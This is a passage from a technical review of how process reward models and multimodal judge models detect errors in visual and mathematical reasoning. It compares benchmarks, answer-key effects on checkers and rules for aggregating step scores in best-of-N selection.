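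Khanbayov and Kurban also tried blank and mismatched pictures. The four proprietary checkers changed their verdict in 77% of cases when the picture was blank, but only 57% when it was the wrong picture. Four open general-purpose models changed theirs less often for a blank picture (24%) than for a wrong one (41%). The proprietary results suggest that a checker can respond to a missing picture without relying much on what a picture shows. This is another reason to be cautious in interpreting EVPV-PRM's drop when Wang and colleagues removed the picture.

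These results are for verdicts on whole solutions. Of the 242 questions, 204 are about charts or come from a test of visual illusions and related errors, and only 16 come from MathVista, a collection of mathematics problems. This may explain why VisualPRM chose the correct version 85% of the time here but only 64% of the time when Gui and colleagues changed relations in mathematical diagrams. Reading the height of a bar may be easier for it than working out which side is opposite an angle.

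Gui and colleagues have also built RelProcessBench, which tests how checkers score individual steps when the picture changes. It contains 24,300 generated pictures of shapes, charts and networks. For each scene, a program makes one edit that matters to the task and one that doesn't, then works out which steps are still true. Moving a square can make "E is left of R" false while "C points to D" remains true, so a checker should lower only the first step's score.

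VisualPRM scored 58.5 on this test. RelPRM, which Gui and colleagues trained on similar pictures, scored 68.4. Its training rewards it for changing a step's score when an edit changes whether the step is true, and for leaving the score alone when the edit is irrelevant. Its training also includes simplified pictures with distracting objects removed. The training carried over to other problems to some extent. RelPRM scored 66.2 on VisualProcessBench, 4.2 points above VisualPRM, and got 82 of the 100 relation pairs right.

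Existing tests of step-level checkers with missing or edited pictures leave a gap. Wang and colleagues removed the picture from real mathematics problems and reported only the change in macro F1, which doesn't show how many verdicts changed. RelProcessBench tracks individual steps, but its pictures are generated scenes, simpler and more uniform than the diagrams in school problems.

### Visual puzzles and photographs

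In two other tests, checkers look for errors in reasoning about pictures, though neither test is about school mathematics. *PRISM-Bench* (Qian, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,044 puzzles from an exercise book, such as continuing a pattern or folding a shape. OpenAI's o3 inserted one error into each solution and rewrote the later steps to fit it. The checker has to name the first wrong step.

In October 2025, the best model, Skywork-R1V3-38B, found it in 62.3% of cases, compared with 52.6% for GPT-5 and 47.9% for o3 itself. Averaged over all 21 models, accuracy was 33% for errors in reading the picture and 44% for errors in logic.

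That difference doesn't necessarily mean visual errors are harder to find. Many of the logical errors are wrong conclusions, which tend to come near the end of a solution, so a weak model could find them by naming late steps often. Idefics2-8B found 47.4% of the logical errors but only 17.5% of all errors. Skywork, GPT-5 and o3 did somewhat better on visual errors than on logical ones.

A checker can detect some of the visual errors from the text alone. In one example, the correct step is that two creases in a sheet of paper aren't parallel. In the wrong version, the reasoning is that they cross the same area, so "effectively, they are parallel for our purposes".

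Qian and colleagues found that models often noticed a conspicuous contradiction late in the solution but missed the earlier step where a small visual detail was overlooked. Models that were better at solving the puzzles tended to be better at finding errors, with a rank correlation of 0.62, but GPT-5, the best solver, came sixth at finding errors.

The second test uses natural errors. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *What, Whether and How?*, collected 1,206 solutions from solvers that crop and zoom into a picture while they work, an approach called "thinking with images". The questions involve recognising objects, judging positions and following movement. Five annotators labelled the 12,714 steps and sorted the errors into seven kinds. The table shows how well three models and people detected each kind, in percent:

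| Kind of error | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Ovis2-34B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to find an object | 64.0 | 61.5 | 66.2 | 82.2 |
| Gets a colour, material, shape or state wrong | 52.9 | 61.8 | 56.4 | 85.4 |
| Misunderstands a relation, such as "left of" | 40.1 | 44.9 | 41.6 | 85.1 |
| Misunderstands the question | 58.2 | 49.3 | 47.0 | 83.2 |
| Gives a right answer that doesn't fit the reasoning | 79.3 | 51.7 | 68.3 | 85.8 |
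| Uses an image tool wrongly | 4.6 | 38.2 | 57.5 | 82.3 |
| Continues after finding the answer | 33.3 | 70.8 | 45.6 | 87.2 |

All three models were worse at detecting wrong relations than missing objects or wrong attributes, while people found relations no harder. This fits the weakness that Gui and colleagues found in VisualPRM. Most models also judged steps that extract part of the picture less accurately than steps written in words.

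The overall accuracies are harder to interpret. A checker that approved every step would be right on 52.8% of them, yet Gemini's overall accuracy was 36.8%. The best F1 of any model was only 45.7. LLaVA-OneVision-7B had the highest accuracy, 52.4%, but its F1 was 2.6, which suggests that it approved nearly every step.

Zhou and colleagues also report that Gemini was right on 78.9% of correct samples and 38.8% of incorrect ones, which they take as evidence of a bias towards approval. The overall accuracy of 36.8% is lower than both figures, so it can't be their average, and the researchers must have calculated it differently or on different data. The bias is still plausible, since VisualProcessBench and PRMBench found the same tendency in other checkers.

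## How often do wrong steps lead to a right answer, and do checkers notice?

The solver that put the graph's sharp corner at x = −2 also got the answer wrong, so anyone with an answer key could reject its solution. Other false claims, such as "AB is parallel to DE" in the problem with the parallel lines AB and CD, don't change the answer. Uesato and colleagues found wrong steps in 11% to 20% of the solutions with right answers to grade-school problems without pictures. For problems with pictures, researchers began to look at solvers' steps in 2024.

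### Scoring the solver's steps

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *MathVerse*, had GPT-4 extract the key steps from each solution. GPT-4 saw only the solution at this stage, so that it wouldn't try to solve the problem itself. GPT-4V then marked each step as correct or incorrect, using the question, the picture and the right answer. The solution's score is

0.7 × (share of key steps that are correct) + 0.3 × (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0)

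If the key steps of the false geometry solution are its four lines, three are correct and the score is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 = 0.825. With a wrong answer, the same steps would score 0.525. The formula therefore deducts fairly little for a false reason and gives a lot of credit to solutions that go wrong late. When GPT-4V solved problems itself, it scored 54.4 on this measure, although only 39.4% of its answers were right.

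Zhang and colleagues also counted how often GPT-4V reached a right answer with partly or entirely wrong reasoning. In the version of the problems with the most text, the figure was 15.3%, apparently as a share of all problems. GPT-4V answered 54.7% of them correctly, so more than a quarter of its right answers would have come with a wrong step. This estimate is rough because GPT-4V marked its own work. About 62% of the problems were multiple-choice, which lets a solver recover from a bad argument by picking the nearest option.

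Qiao, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *We-Math*, tested the parts of a problem separately and ignored the written steps. Experts split each problem into sub-problems, one for each mathematical concept. For the parallel lines, one sub-problem might ask for angle C in triangle CDE. The next would supply the result, 32°, and ask for angle B. Qiao and colleagues call it "rote memorization" when a model solves the whole problem but fails a sub-problem. This happened in nearly 36% of the whole problems that G-LLaVA-13B solved, even under a lenient rule that counts a two-part problem as rote memorization only if the model fails both parts.

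A model can answer the original question correctly but fail the last sub-problem, which is the same question with the earlier results filled in. Memorisation could explain this, but so could lucky guessing, since all the questions in the test were multiple-choice.

For *MM-MATH*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2024) collected 5,929 problems from Chinese middle schools and had GPT-4V compare each solution with a reference solution. GPT-4V identified the first error and assigned it one of four causes: misreading the diagram, faulty reasoning, wrong calculation or misunderstanding the text. Misread diagrams accounted for more than half of the errors. Sun and colleagues designed this analysis to explain wrong answers, so it is little help in estimating how many right answers come from solutions with a wrong step.

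The survey by Yang and colleagues groups these three benchmarks together, but a good score on *We-Math* means that a model can solve the parts of a problem, and on *MathVerse* it means that GPT-4V rated the model's written response highly.

### Reasoning models in MM-THEBench

These benchmarks appeared before reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. *MM-THEBench* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 such models from 2025 on 1,340 questions from eight existing datasets. About a fifth of the questions are about mathematics, and the rest are about charts, spatial relations, videos and other subjects.

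Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote reference steps for each question, about four on average, and human annotators corrected them. Gemini then turned the steps into a list of criteria worth different numbers of points. Qwen3-32B, a text-only model, split each chain of thought into steps and matched them with the reference steps. It then marked the solution against the criteria and decided whether each failure was caused by a hallucination, which here can be a false fact, a misreading of the picture or an invalid inference.

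Precision is the share of the solver's steps that are correct and match a reference step. Recall is the share of reference steps that the solver reproduced. The last column shows how free the solution was of hallucinations, with 100 as the best score. These are some of the results on questions with images:

| Solver | Right answers | Precision | Recall | F1 | Free of hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
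| MiniCPM-4.5V | 50.8 | 17.8 | 42.5 | 24.1 | 90.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 61.1 | 25.6 | 53.6 | 33.2 | 93.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.6 | 23.4 | 58.3 | 31.8 | 94.1 |
| o3 | 65.6 | 37.5 | 59.6 | 44.8 | 95.0 |
| GPT-5 | 67.9 | 39.6 | 59.2 | 46.2 | 94.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.3 | 39.9 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 95.7 |

Qwen3-VL-235B gave more right answers than any other model, yet fewer than a quarter of its steps counted as correct and relevant. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models' steps are much worse than their answers and don't faithfully explain how the models decide.

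The scores don't justify such a strong conclusion. Suppose the reference has four steps, and a solver writes all four correctly along with eight other true statements. The solver has made no mistakes and its recall is 100%, but its precision is 4/12 = 33% and its F1 is 50%. The high scores in the last column suggest that many of the unmatched steps were unnecessary rather than false.

The way the researchers obtained the steps also affects the comparison between models. They couldn't see the chains of thought of GPT-5, o3 and the Gemini models, so they prompted these models to write out their steps in the answer. A written-up solution is tidier than rough work, which probably explains much of GPT-5's lead over Qwen3-VL-235B in precision. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a further advantage because it wrote the first draft of the reference steps.

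Fewer than 15% of the solutions with right answers had a hallucination in the steps, compared with more than 30% of those with wrong answers. Across eight models, between 49% and 65% of answers were wrong when the solver had misread the picture, and between 65% and 85% were wrong when it had reasoned badly. The difference was statistically significant for five of the eight models. These figures show that perception errors often lead to wrong answers, although Huang and colleagues write that they rarely do. Still, a third to a half of the solutions with a misreading ended in the right answer. For example, a solver might wrongly claim that E is the midpoint of BC but never use the claim.

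The 15% may be too low, because Qwen3-32B wasn't given the pictures. It could detect a misreading only if the misreading conflicted with the question, the reference steps or another part of the solution. If the reference steps didn't mention where E lies on BC, it could miss the false claim about the midpoint.

### Harmless slips and failed arguments

If a solver makes a false claim about a midpoint but never uses it, the error is a slip. The false claim that AB is parallel to DE is more serious, because the solver gives it as the reason for the answer. To count the right answers that depend on a failed argument, someone has to examine how the solver uses each false step.

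*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) did this for physics problems without pictures. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions for testing AI models. The errors in the 237 solutions are all natural. AI models labelled all the solutions, physicists labelled most of them, and the lead author settled the disagreements.

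Of the 237 solutions, 154 had a right answer, and 24 of those (16%) contained at least one false step. Yeadon and colleagues sorted the 24 by the role of the false step:

| Where the false step occurs | Solutions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In exploratory reasoning, or in a claim that the solver later repairs | 8 | The solver gives the rank of a matrix as 1, then calculates it correctly |
| In a claim that the answer doesn't need | 7 | The solver describes a wave's phase wrongly, but the question is about its amplitude |
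| In a calculation whose error doesn't affect the result | 7 | A wrong factor of 1 or −1 appears twice and cancels out |
| In the argument for the answer | 2 | The solver explains why the wrong quantity decreases |

The supporting argument failed in only two cases. One question asked how a mute on a violin's bridge changes several physical parameters, and whether the last one goes up or down. The solver argued that the amplitude goes down, but the last parameter was the resonance frequency. The frequency also goes down, so the answer was right. The other question asked how many values in a spectrum lie below 14. The solver wrongly claimed that two of them were exactly equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, both below 14, so the count was still correct.

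Two out of 154 is 1.3%, far below the 16% for false steps of any kind. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and the questions called for exact answers, which makes lucky guesses less likely than in a multiple-choice test. But the gap is large enough to show that counting right answers with wrong steps can greatly exaggerate how often a solver gets lucky. The 16% also depends on what counts as a false step. Excluding the eight repaired or exploratory errors would lower it to 10%.

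A developer who only wants the right answer can ignore most of these slips, but they matter more in solutions used for teaching or as training data.

### A sound solution may not show how the model found the answer

Step labels measure only whether the written argument is sound, not how the model found its answer. A model that memorized the answer to the parallel-lines problem, 32°, during training could still write four correct steps that lead to it. A checker should approve all four because they prove the answer, even though they don't show how the model found it. Conversely, "AB is parallel to DE" is a bad argument, but it may accurately describe what led the model to 32°. To find out whether a model relied on a step, researchers have to change the step and see whether the answer changes.

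Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *See2Think*, did this with the drawings that models use while they reason. The model can ask for an extra line or a mark on the diagram. A separate program draws it and returns the edited picture, and the model continues from there. In one set of runs, the researchers returned a plausible but corrupted picture instead. If the model relies on the drawings, its accuracy should fall. These are the results on 100 geometry problems, as percentages of right answers:

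| Solver | Reasoning in text only | With drawings | With corrupted drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81 | 46 | 55 |
| o3 | 35 | 24 | 27 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84 | 77 | 76 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 30 | 30 | 33 |

Corrupting the drawings lowered Gemini's score by one point, and the other three models scored slightly higher with the corrupted drawings. But on questions about objects in three-dimensional scenes, average accuracy dropped from 63.6% to 50.0%. A geometry solution may therefore appear to depend on an extra line when the model would have reached the same answer without it.

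There are other possible explanations. The models still had the original diagram and may have noticed that something was wrong with the new one. The drawing program also often failed to carry out requests properly, so some of the ordinary drawings were misleading too. Finally, corruption could have changed equal numbers of answers from right to wrong and from wrong to right, which would leave accuracy the same even though the model relied on the drawings.

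### Choosing between a clean solution and a flawed one

*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* tests whether checkers notice a flaw when the answer is right, using 738 pairs of solutions from its benchmark, M-JudgeBench. The researchers chose fairly easy questions that several models had answered correctly. They had a model insert one kind of flaw into a copy of a solution while keeping the final answer. The checker sees both versions and has to pick the better one.

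The flaw is a misreading of the picture, a logical error, or an incidental slip such as a misspelling or swapped digits. The table shows the percentage of the time that checkers from 2025 and earlier picked the original; guessing would give 50%.

| Checker | Misreading | Logical error | Incidental slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2 | 97.5 | 92.5 |
| GPT-5, thinking mode | 96.8 | 97.5 | 82.1 |
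| GPT-4o | 90.3 | 97.1 | 70.2 |
| GLM-4.5V, thinking mode | 97.6 | 99.6 | 99.2 |
| GLM-4.5V, ordinary mode | 93.1 | 96.6 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.3 | 95.4 | 76.6 |
| R1-Reward | 79.8 | 79.0 | 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.8 | 58.4 | 41.3 |

The stronger checkers were nearly perfect on misreadings and logical errors. Most of them had more trouble with incidental slips, although GLM-4.5V found almost all of these in its thinking mode. Swapped digits, for example, are easy to miss without comparing the two texts carefully.

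These scores probably overstate how well the checkers would do with a single solution. The two versions are almost identical, so a checker can look where they differ and only has to decide which version of that passage is better.

Checkers can also notice some flaws from the text alone. In one published item about the inheritance of a disease in a family tree, the inserted error changes individual 4 from a daughter to a son, but the rest of the solution still calls individual 4 female. The error isn't really harmless, either, because the solution rules out one type of inheritance on the basis that individual 4 is female, and that step would fail if individual 4 were male.

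The same checkers did much worse on natural errors. Another part of M-JudgeBench pairs a correct solution with an incorrect one by the same solver, with different final answers. When both solutions were short, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the correct one in 73.6% of cases and GPT-5 in 56.8%. Harder questions probably account for some of the drop. The errors also weren't confined to one passage in otherwise identical texts.

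Training can improve a checker's scores on the inserted flaws. After the researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B on ordinary pairs of better and worse responses, its overall score rose from 87.3% to 92.6%. (The 87.3% comes from the separate scores for the three kinds of flaw, which don't match the 84.1% in the summary table.) Adding the paper's own training data, made by searching through many possible solutions, did not raise the score further.

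In the most extreme comparison, the checkers chose between a correct answer with no steps and a full solution with a wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct answer only 23.3% of the time and GPT-4o 4.4%, although both were told to put the accuracy of the answer first. Every solver in the study had failed these questions, so the checkers often couldn't tell which answer was right and chose the more detailed response.

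### What a checker gains from knowing the answer

Telling the checker the right answer would solve that problem, and many tests do so, including the step-judging task in *MPBench*. Yeadon and colleagues tested whether this also makes checkers better at judging the steps. Eight checkers read the 237 physics solutions and had to name the first false step or report that there was none, once without the answer and then again with it. The second time, the instructions included a statement that the answer was known to be correct and a warning that a right answer can follow a false step.

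The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions that the checker flags and the share of sound solutions that it approves. Guessing gives 0.5. The checkers averaged 0.637 without the answer and 0.796 with it, which looks like a big improvement in checking.

Most of it came from solutions with wrong answers. The table shows how many solutions the average checker flagged, with some figures recalculated from the published averages:

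| Type of solution | Number | Flagged without the answer | Flagged with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 83 | about 65% | about 95% |
| Right answer, at least one false step | 24 | about 52% | about 44% |
| Right answer, no false step | 130 | about 34% | about 24% |

Recall rose by 0.299 on the wrong-answer solutions. On the right-answer solutions with a false step, it changed by −0.083 (95% confidence interval −0.196 to +0.030). The second result is no evidence of an improvement, though the sample is too small to establish a decline.

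A wrong final answer proves that a solution contains an error, so a checker that knows the right answer can detect this without reading the steps. When the final answer is right, comparing it with the key can't show whether the steps contain an error. A program that flagged a solution only when its answer differed from the key would catch all 83 solutions with wrong answers, miss all 24 flawed solutions with right answers and approve all 130 sound solutions. Its balanced accuracy would be (83/107 + 1) / 2 = 0.888, well above the average checker's 0.796, although it couldn't locate any of the errors. The checkers located the error in 26% of the flawed solutions without the answer and 38% with it.

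Among solutions with right answers, the checkers were on average only slightly better than chance at telling whether there was a false step, with a balanced accuracy of 0.586 without the answer and 0.597 with it. Many of the errors they missed were minor. Without the answer, they flagged fewer than half of the solutions whose false step was repaired, exploratory or unnecessary, but they flagged the two with a failed argument 88% of the time on average.

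The checkers also varied widely in accuracy. Across all 237 solutions, when checking without the answer, Claude Fable 5 had a balanced accuracy of 0.844 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.795. DeepSeek V4 Flash had 0.525 because it flagged almost everything.

In another version of the test, each checker gave a verdict before seeing the answer and could revise it afterward. Of the solutions they had first approved, the checkers went on to reject an average of 93.8% of those with a wrong answer, but only 18.0% of those with a right answer and a false step. They also withdrew some correct objections when the final answer was right.

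### Swapping the answer

Solutions with right and wrong answers may differ in other ways, such as how obvious their errors are. Yeadon and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with seven of the checkers, keeping the solution the same and changing only the supposedly correct answer.

In the parallel-lines problem, suppose a solver wrongly puts A and D on the same side of BC and concludes that angle B is 148°. If the researchers tell the checker that the correct answer is 32°, it should flag the solution. They would then give it the same solution but tell it that the correct answer is 148°. The step about A and D is still wrong, so a checker that judged only the steps would flag the solution again.

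The researchers tested the checkers on 82 physics solutions that had wrong answers. When the checkers were told that a solution's wrong answer was correct, the share of solutions they flagged fell by 66 percentage points. That share was also 39 points lower than when they were given no answer, so the false answer led them to approve errors they would otherwise have caught.

In 177 cases, a checker had already identified the exact step containing one of these errors without knowing the answer. When it was then given the true answer, it approved the solution in only 2 of those cases. When it was given the matching false answer, it approved the solution in 98 of them, or 55%.

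Stronger checkers were also affected. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of these solutions when given no answer, but only 19% when given the matching false answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 84% to 27%. Both fell below the 37% that Qwen2.5-72B flagged when given no answer, which was the lowest rate for that condition in this comparison.

The opposite swap made checkers find errors in sound solutions. The researchers took 50 solutions with a right answer and no false step, and told the checkers that another solver's wrong answer was the correct one. The share of solutions flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the checker blamed a step in the middle of the solution instead of just objecting to the conclusion. If the labels are right, those steps were correct, and the checker faulted them because the conclusion looked wrong.

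The experiment shows that the match between the two answers strongly influences how a checker judges the steps. Checkers still flagged 45% of the errors they had previously located, so it doesn't show that they ignore the steps altogether. It is also reasonable to trust an answer that the instructions describe as correct, and a match with a reliable answer key is evidence that a solution is sound. But a test that supplies the answer can't show whether a checker reads the argument or relies on the match.

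Yeadon and colleagues recommend testing checkers without the answer and reporting separate scores for solutions whose final answers are right. They also suggest swapping the answer as an easy way to measure how much a checker depends on it. Their experiments leave out pictures because some of the checkers couldn't accept images, so the size of the effect on visual mathematics is still unknown.

Published benchmarks also contain unreliable answer keys. When the researchers reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, they found 16 whose official answer was wrong or physically flawed. If a solver makes the same mistake as the answer key, a checker that has the key is likely to approve the solution.

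## Does a checker that scores well also pick better solutions?

Developers can use a checker for best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of several solutions. *MPBench* tests this use, but always includes a correct reference solution among the candidates. In the experiments below, the solver generates all the candidates, so they can all be wrong.

### From step scores to a choice

An aggregation rule turns a PRM's step scores into one score for the solution. In the problem with the parallel lines AB and CD, suppose a PRM gives the four steps of a correct solution 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.80. Another solution puts A and D on the same side of BC in step 3 and gets 148° instead of 32°. Its steps score 0.98, 0.96, 0.40 and 0.94. For a solution with T steps and scores p₁, p₂, …, p_T, these are the common rules:

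| Rule | Formula | Correct solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T) / T | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Minimum | min(p₁, p₂, …, p_T) | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Maximum | max(p₁, p₂, …, p_T) | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Product | p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Last step | p_T | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The PRM gave the false step by far the lowest of the eight scores, but only the minimum and the product lead to the right choice. With the mean, three high scores outweigh the low one. The maximum depends only on the highest-scoring step, and the last-step rule uses only the final step's score.

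The product has a different weakness because every extra step lowers it. Ten steps scored 0.95 each have a product of 0.60, while three steps scored 0.85 each have a product of 0.61, so a careful long solution can score lower than a sketchy short one.

### Eight attempts with VisualPRM

In March 2025, *VisualPRM* reported an experiment with six open solvers on seven benchmarks, five of them in mathematics. Each solver wrote eight solutions per problem, and the researchers kept the one whose steps the checker scored highest on average. InternVL2.5-8B's average score rose from 32.8 to 41.2, and the other solvers gained between 3.7 and 8.9 points. Choosing one of InternVL2.5-8B's eight solutions at random gave 33.0, so its gain came from the checker's choices.

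Voting, which takes the most common answer among the eight, achieved much of that gain without a checker. It was 2.4 points behind VisualPRM, so it must have scored about 38.8. An outcome reward model trained on nearly the same data was 1.5 points behind VisualPRM.

With 128 solutions per problem, VisualPRM's lead grew to 3.1 points over voting and 4.3 over the outcome reward model. The outcome reward model did worse with 128 solutions than with 64. A larger set is more likely to contain a good solution, but also a bad one that the checker overrates.

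The same experiment compared several checkers and three aggregation rules, again with InternVL2.5-8B as the solver:

| Checker | VisualProcessBench | Selection, mean | Selection, minimum | Selection, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B, prompted | 48.0 | 33.2 | – | – |
| InternVL2.5-78B, prompted | 52.6 | 34.2 | – | – |
| PRM trained on whether a step raises the chance of success | 55.0 | 37.4 | 36.8 | 36.9 |
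| VisualPRM, trained only up to the first error | 61.6 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 37.0 |
| VisualPRM | 62.0 | 41.1 | 40.4 | 35.9 |

(The main results have 41.2 instead of 41.1 for VisualPRM with the mean.)

Checkers that were better at judging steps were also better at choosing solutions. The two prompted models approved most steps, so they gave most solutions similar scores and chose among them little better than at random. A bias towards approval therefore harms selection as well as error detection.

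But the rule for combining step scores also matters. VisualPRM's selection score varies by more than five points across its row, even though its step verdicts are the same in every column. Taking the maximum did worst because most solutions start with a step that scores close to 1, whether or not they go wrong later.

### No rule is best everywhere

The maximum did much better in *MM-PRM* (2025), which presents one of the two PRMs that Chan and colleagues later tested on PRMBench-V. Its developers trained it on about 747,000 automatically generated step labels for 10,000 school problems. They then had five solvers write 16 solutions to each problem in five benchmarks, and compared six aggregation rules.

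Two of the rules convert each step's score p to odds, p / (1 − p), so a score of 0.8 becomes 4 and a score of 0.99 becomes 99. The mean odds rule averages these values, so steps with scores near 1 dominate the result. The sum of log-odds rule adds their logarithms, so a step raises the total if its score is above 0.5 and lowers it if the score is below 0.5.

The table averages the published results over all 25 combinations of solver and benchmark. A random choice averages 36.5.

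| Rule | Average accuracy | Best or tied for best | Worse than a random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean odds | 42.8 | 9 of 25 | 0 |
| Mean | 42.3 | 5 | 0 |
| Maximum | 42.3 | 9 | 0 |
| Sum of log-odds | 40.2 | 5 | 2 |
| Minimum | 39.7 | 1 | 5 |
| Product | 39.0 | 1 | 4 |

The failures were most severe with InternVL2.5-8B on Olympiad problems. A random choice was right 5.2% of the time, while choosing by the mean score was right 15.3% of the time and choosing by the product only 2.0%. This may be because the product and the minimum favour short solutions, which have fewer steps that could score badly. The sum of log-odds, which was right only 1.3% of the time, would also favour short solutions on hard problems, where most scores may be below 0.5. If this solver sometimes gave an answer with hardly any working, these rules would tend to pick it.

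The type of training label also affects the results. MM-PRM learned to predict the share of continuations from a step that reach the right answer. Training it on yes-or-no labels instead lowered accuracy with the mean from 43.0% to 34.4% on the paper's own test problems, barely above the 33.9% for a random choice. Accuracy with the minimum fell only from 37.4% to 36.8%. VisualPRM uses yes-or-no labels and does well with the mean, so the type of label alone doesn't determine the best rule.

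Zhang and colleagues compared PRMs trained on human and automatic labels for problems without pictures. They give a theoretical reason to match the rule for combining step scores to the type of label. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, taking the product or the minimum is sensible. But a PRM trained on automatic labels estimates the chance of success, as a value model does. Each estimate already reflects the earlier steps, so multiplying them counts the same information repeatedly. The last estimate covers the whole solution, so it is the natural score to use.

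Their experiments supported this. The last-step rule worked better for PRMs trained on automatic labels, while the product and the minimum worked better for those trained on human labels or on a language model's verdicts. Neither *VisualPRM* nor *MM-PRM* tested the last-step rule, so their results don't show whether the same pattern holds for problems with pictures.

### Athena and the problem of different solutions

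In *Athena*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the last-step rule on problems with pictures. They trained a PRM, Athena-PRM, on only about 5,000 automatically labelled solutions. To label each step, they had a weak model and a strong model both complete the solution from that step, and kept the label only if the two models' results agreed. On 50 problems with human labels, this raised label accuracy from 83.4% with the strong model alone to 94.1%.

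When Qwen2.5-VL-7B generated eight solutions to each MathVista problem, the minimum rule gave 75.2%, the last-step rule 75.1% and the product rule 74.5%. MathVista has 1,000 questions, so these results are practically tied. All three beat voting (71.6%) and an outcome reward model (72.8%).

Athena-PRM also seems to show that a checker can judge steps better without always selecting better solutions. It scored 65.9 on VisualProcessBench, 3.9 points more than VisualPRM. But with InternVL2.5-8B as the solver, its selection results were worse than VisualPRM's on three of the seven benchmarks. On MathVerse, for example, Athena-PRM scored 26.1 and VisualPRM scored 35.8.

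The comparison is unfair because Wang and colleagues copied VisualPRM's results from its own paper, where it chose from a different set of solutions. Athena-PRM's set seems to have been worse, since voting averaged 36.0 on it over the seven benchmarks, compared with about 38.8 in the VisualPRM experiment. Athena-PRM averaged 39.2, 3.2 points more than voting on the same solutions, whereas VisualPRM beat voting by 2.4. By this measure, Athena-PRM was slightly better at choosing solutions as well as at judging steps.

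### Does PRMBench-V predict selection?

Chan and colleagues make the most explicit claim that scores on a step benchmark predict how well checkers pick solutions. They had Gemma 3 12B and LLaVA-1.5-7B write up to 16 solutions to each problem in MMK12, a collection of school problems with pictures, and had checkers choose among them. With 16 solutions per problem, the checkers' strict accuracy on PRMBench-V correlated with the accuracy of the answers they chose (r = 0.86 for both solvers).

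Each correlation is calculated from only seven checkers. The standard Fisher transformation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.31 to 0.98, so the true relationship could be anything from weak to nearly perfect. Even that interval assumes that the checkers are independent, but they come from just three model families. An eighth checker, InternVL3-8B, was used in the selection experiment but isn't included in the correlations.

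The results on other problems are more mixed:

| Problems | Solutions by Gemma 3 12B | Solutions by LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MMK12 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| MathVista | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| M3CoT | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Geometry3K | 0.56 | 0.89 |

MMK12 and MathVista supplied 662 of PRMBench-V's 907 questions, while M3CoT and Geometry3K supplied none. With seven checkers, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant, and three of the four correlations on unfamiliar problems are lower. The fourth, 0.89, comes from problems that LLaVA answered correctly less than 4% of the time, whichever checker chose its answer.

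The correlation also varies with the number of solutions. For LLaVA on MMK12, it was 0.47 with two solutions, 0.75 with four and 0.66 with eight. Chan and colleagues describe the correlations as lying between 0.75 and 0.90, but 0.47 and 0.66 are below that range.

To choose solutions, the checkers rated each one from 0 to 5 on nine qualities instead of looking for wrong steps. These qualities, such as freedom from circular logic, corresponded to PRMBench-V's kinds of error. The prompt also asked for a tenth rating, for accuracy, which depended partly on whether the final answer was right. A checker could therefore solve the problem itself and give higher ratings to solutions that reached the same answer.

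General ability could also explain the correlation, because large models tend to be better than small ones at both finding errors and solving problems. To separate error detection from general ability, researchers would need to compare checkers that solve problems equally well but differ in how well they find errors. All seven checkers were prompted models, so the correlation is also weak evidence about PRMs.

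### Weighting scores by reliability

Chan and colleagues use the same ratings in BR2-PRM. If a checker is good at noticing misapplied rules but poor at noticing false statements, a low rating for how rules are applied should count for more than a low rating for whether statements are true. An ordinary average gives both ratings equal weight.

BR2-PRM first tests the checker on solutions with known errors. For each kind of error, it counts how often the checker gives each rating when the error is present and when it is absent. It also estimates how common the error is. It then uses Bayes' rule to turn a rating into the probability that a new solution is free of that error.

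Suppose 20% of solutions misapply a rule. The checker gives a rating of 2 to 40% of those solutions and to 5% of the others. If a new solution gets a 2, the probability that it doesn't misapply a rule is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.40 × 0.2) = 0.04 / 0.12 ≈ 0.33

The rating has lowered the probability from 0.80 to 0.33. Now suppose false statements are as common as before, but 15% of the solutions that contain one get a rating of 2, as do 10% of those that don't. The same calculation gives 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.03) ≈ 0.73, so the rating lowers the probability only slightly. BR2-PRM multiplies the probabilities for all nine kinds of error and picks the solution with the highest product.

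On MMK12, BR2-PRM beat a plain average of the ratings by up to 4.8 percentage points, with the largest gain when Gemma 3 27B was the checker and LLaVA-1.5-7B was the solver. A simpler method, which gives each rating a fixed weight based on the checker's accuracy on that kind of error, scored 1.2 to 1.8 points lower than BR2-PRM, so fixed weights were enough to get most of the largest gain.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the kinds of error are independent, but they overlap heavily in PRMBench-V. A step that claims the angles of a triangle add up to 190° could lower the ratings for false statements, misapplied rules and deceptive steps, and BR2-PRM would then count one mistake three times. The calibration data is also a weakness because every solution in PRMBench-V contains an error, so the examples without a false statement are flawed in some other way. A checker that lowers all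 its ratings when it finds any flaw would therefore look less reliable than it is.

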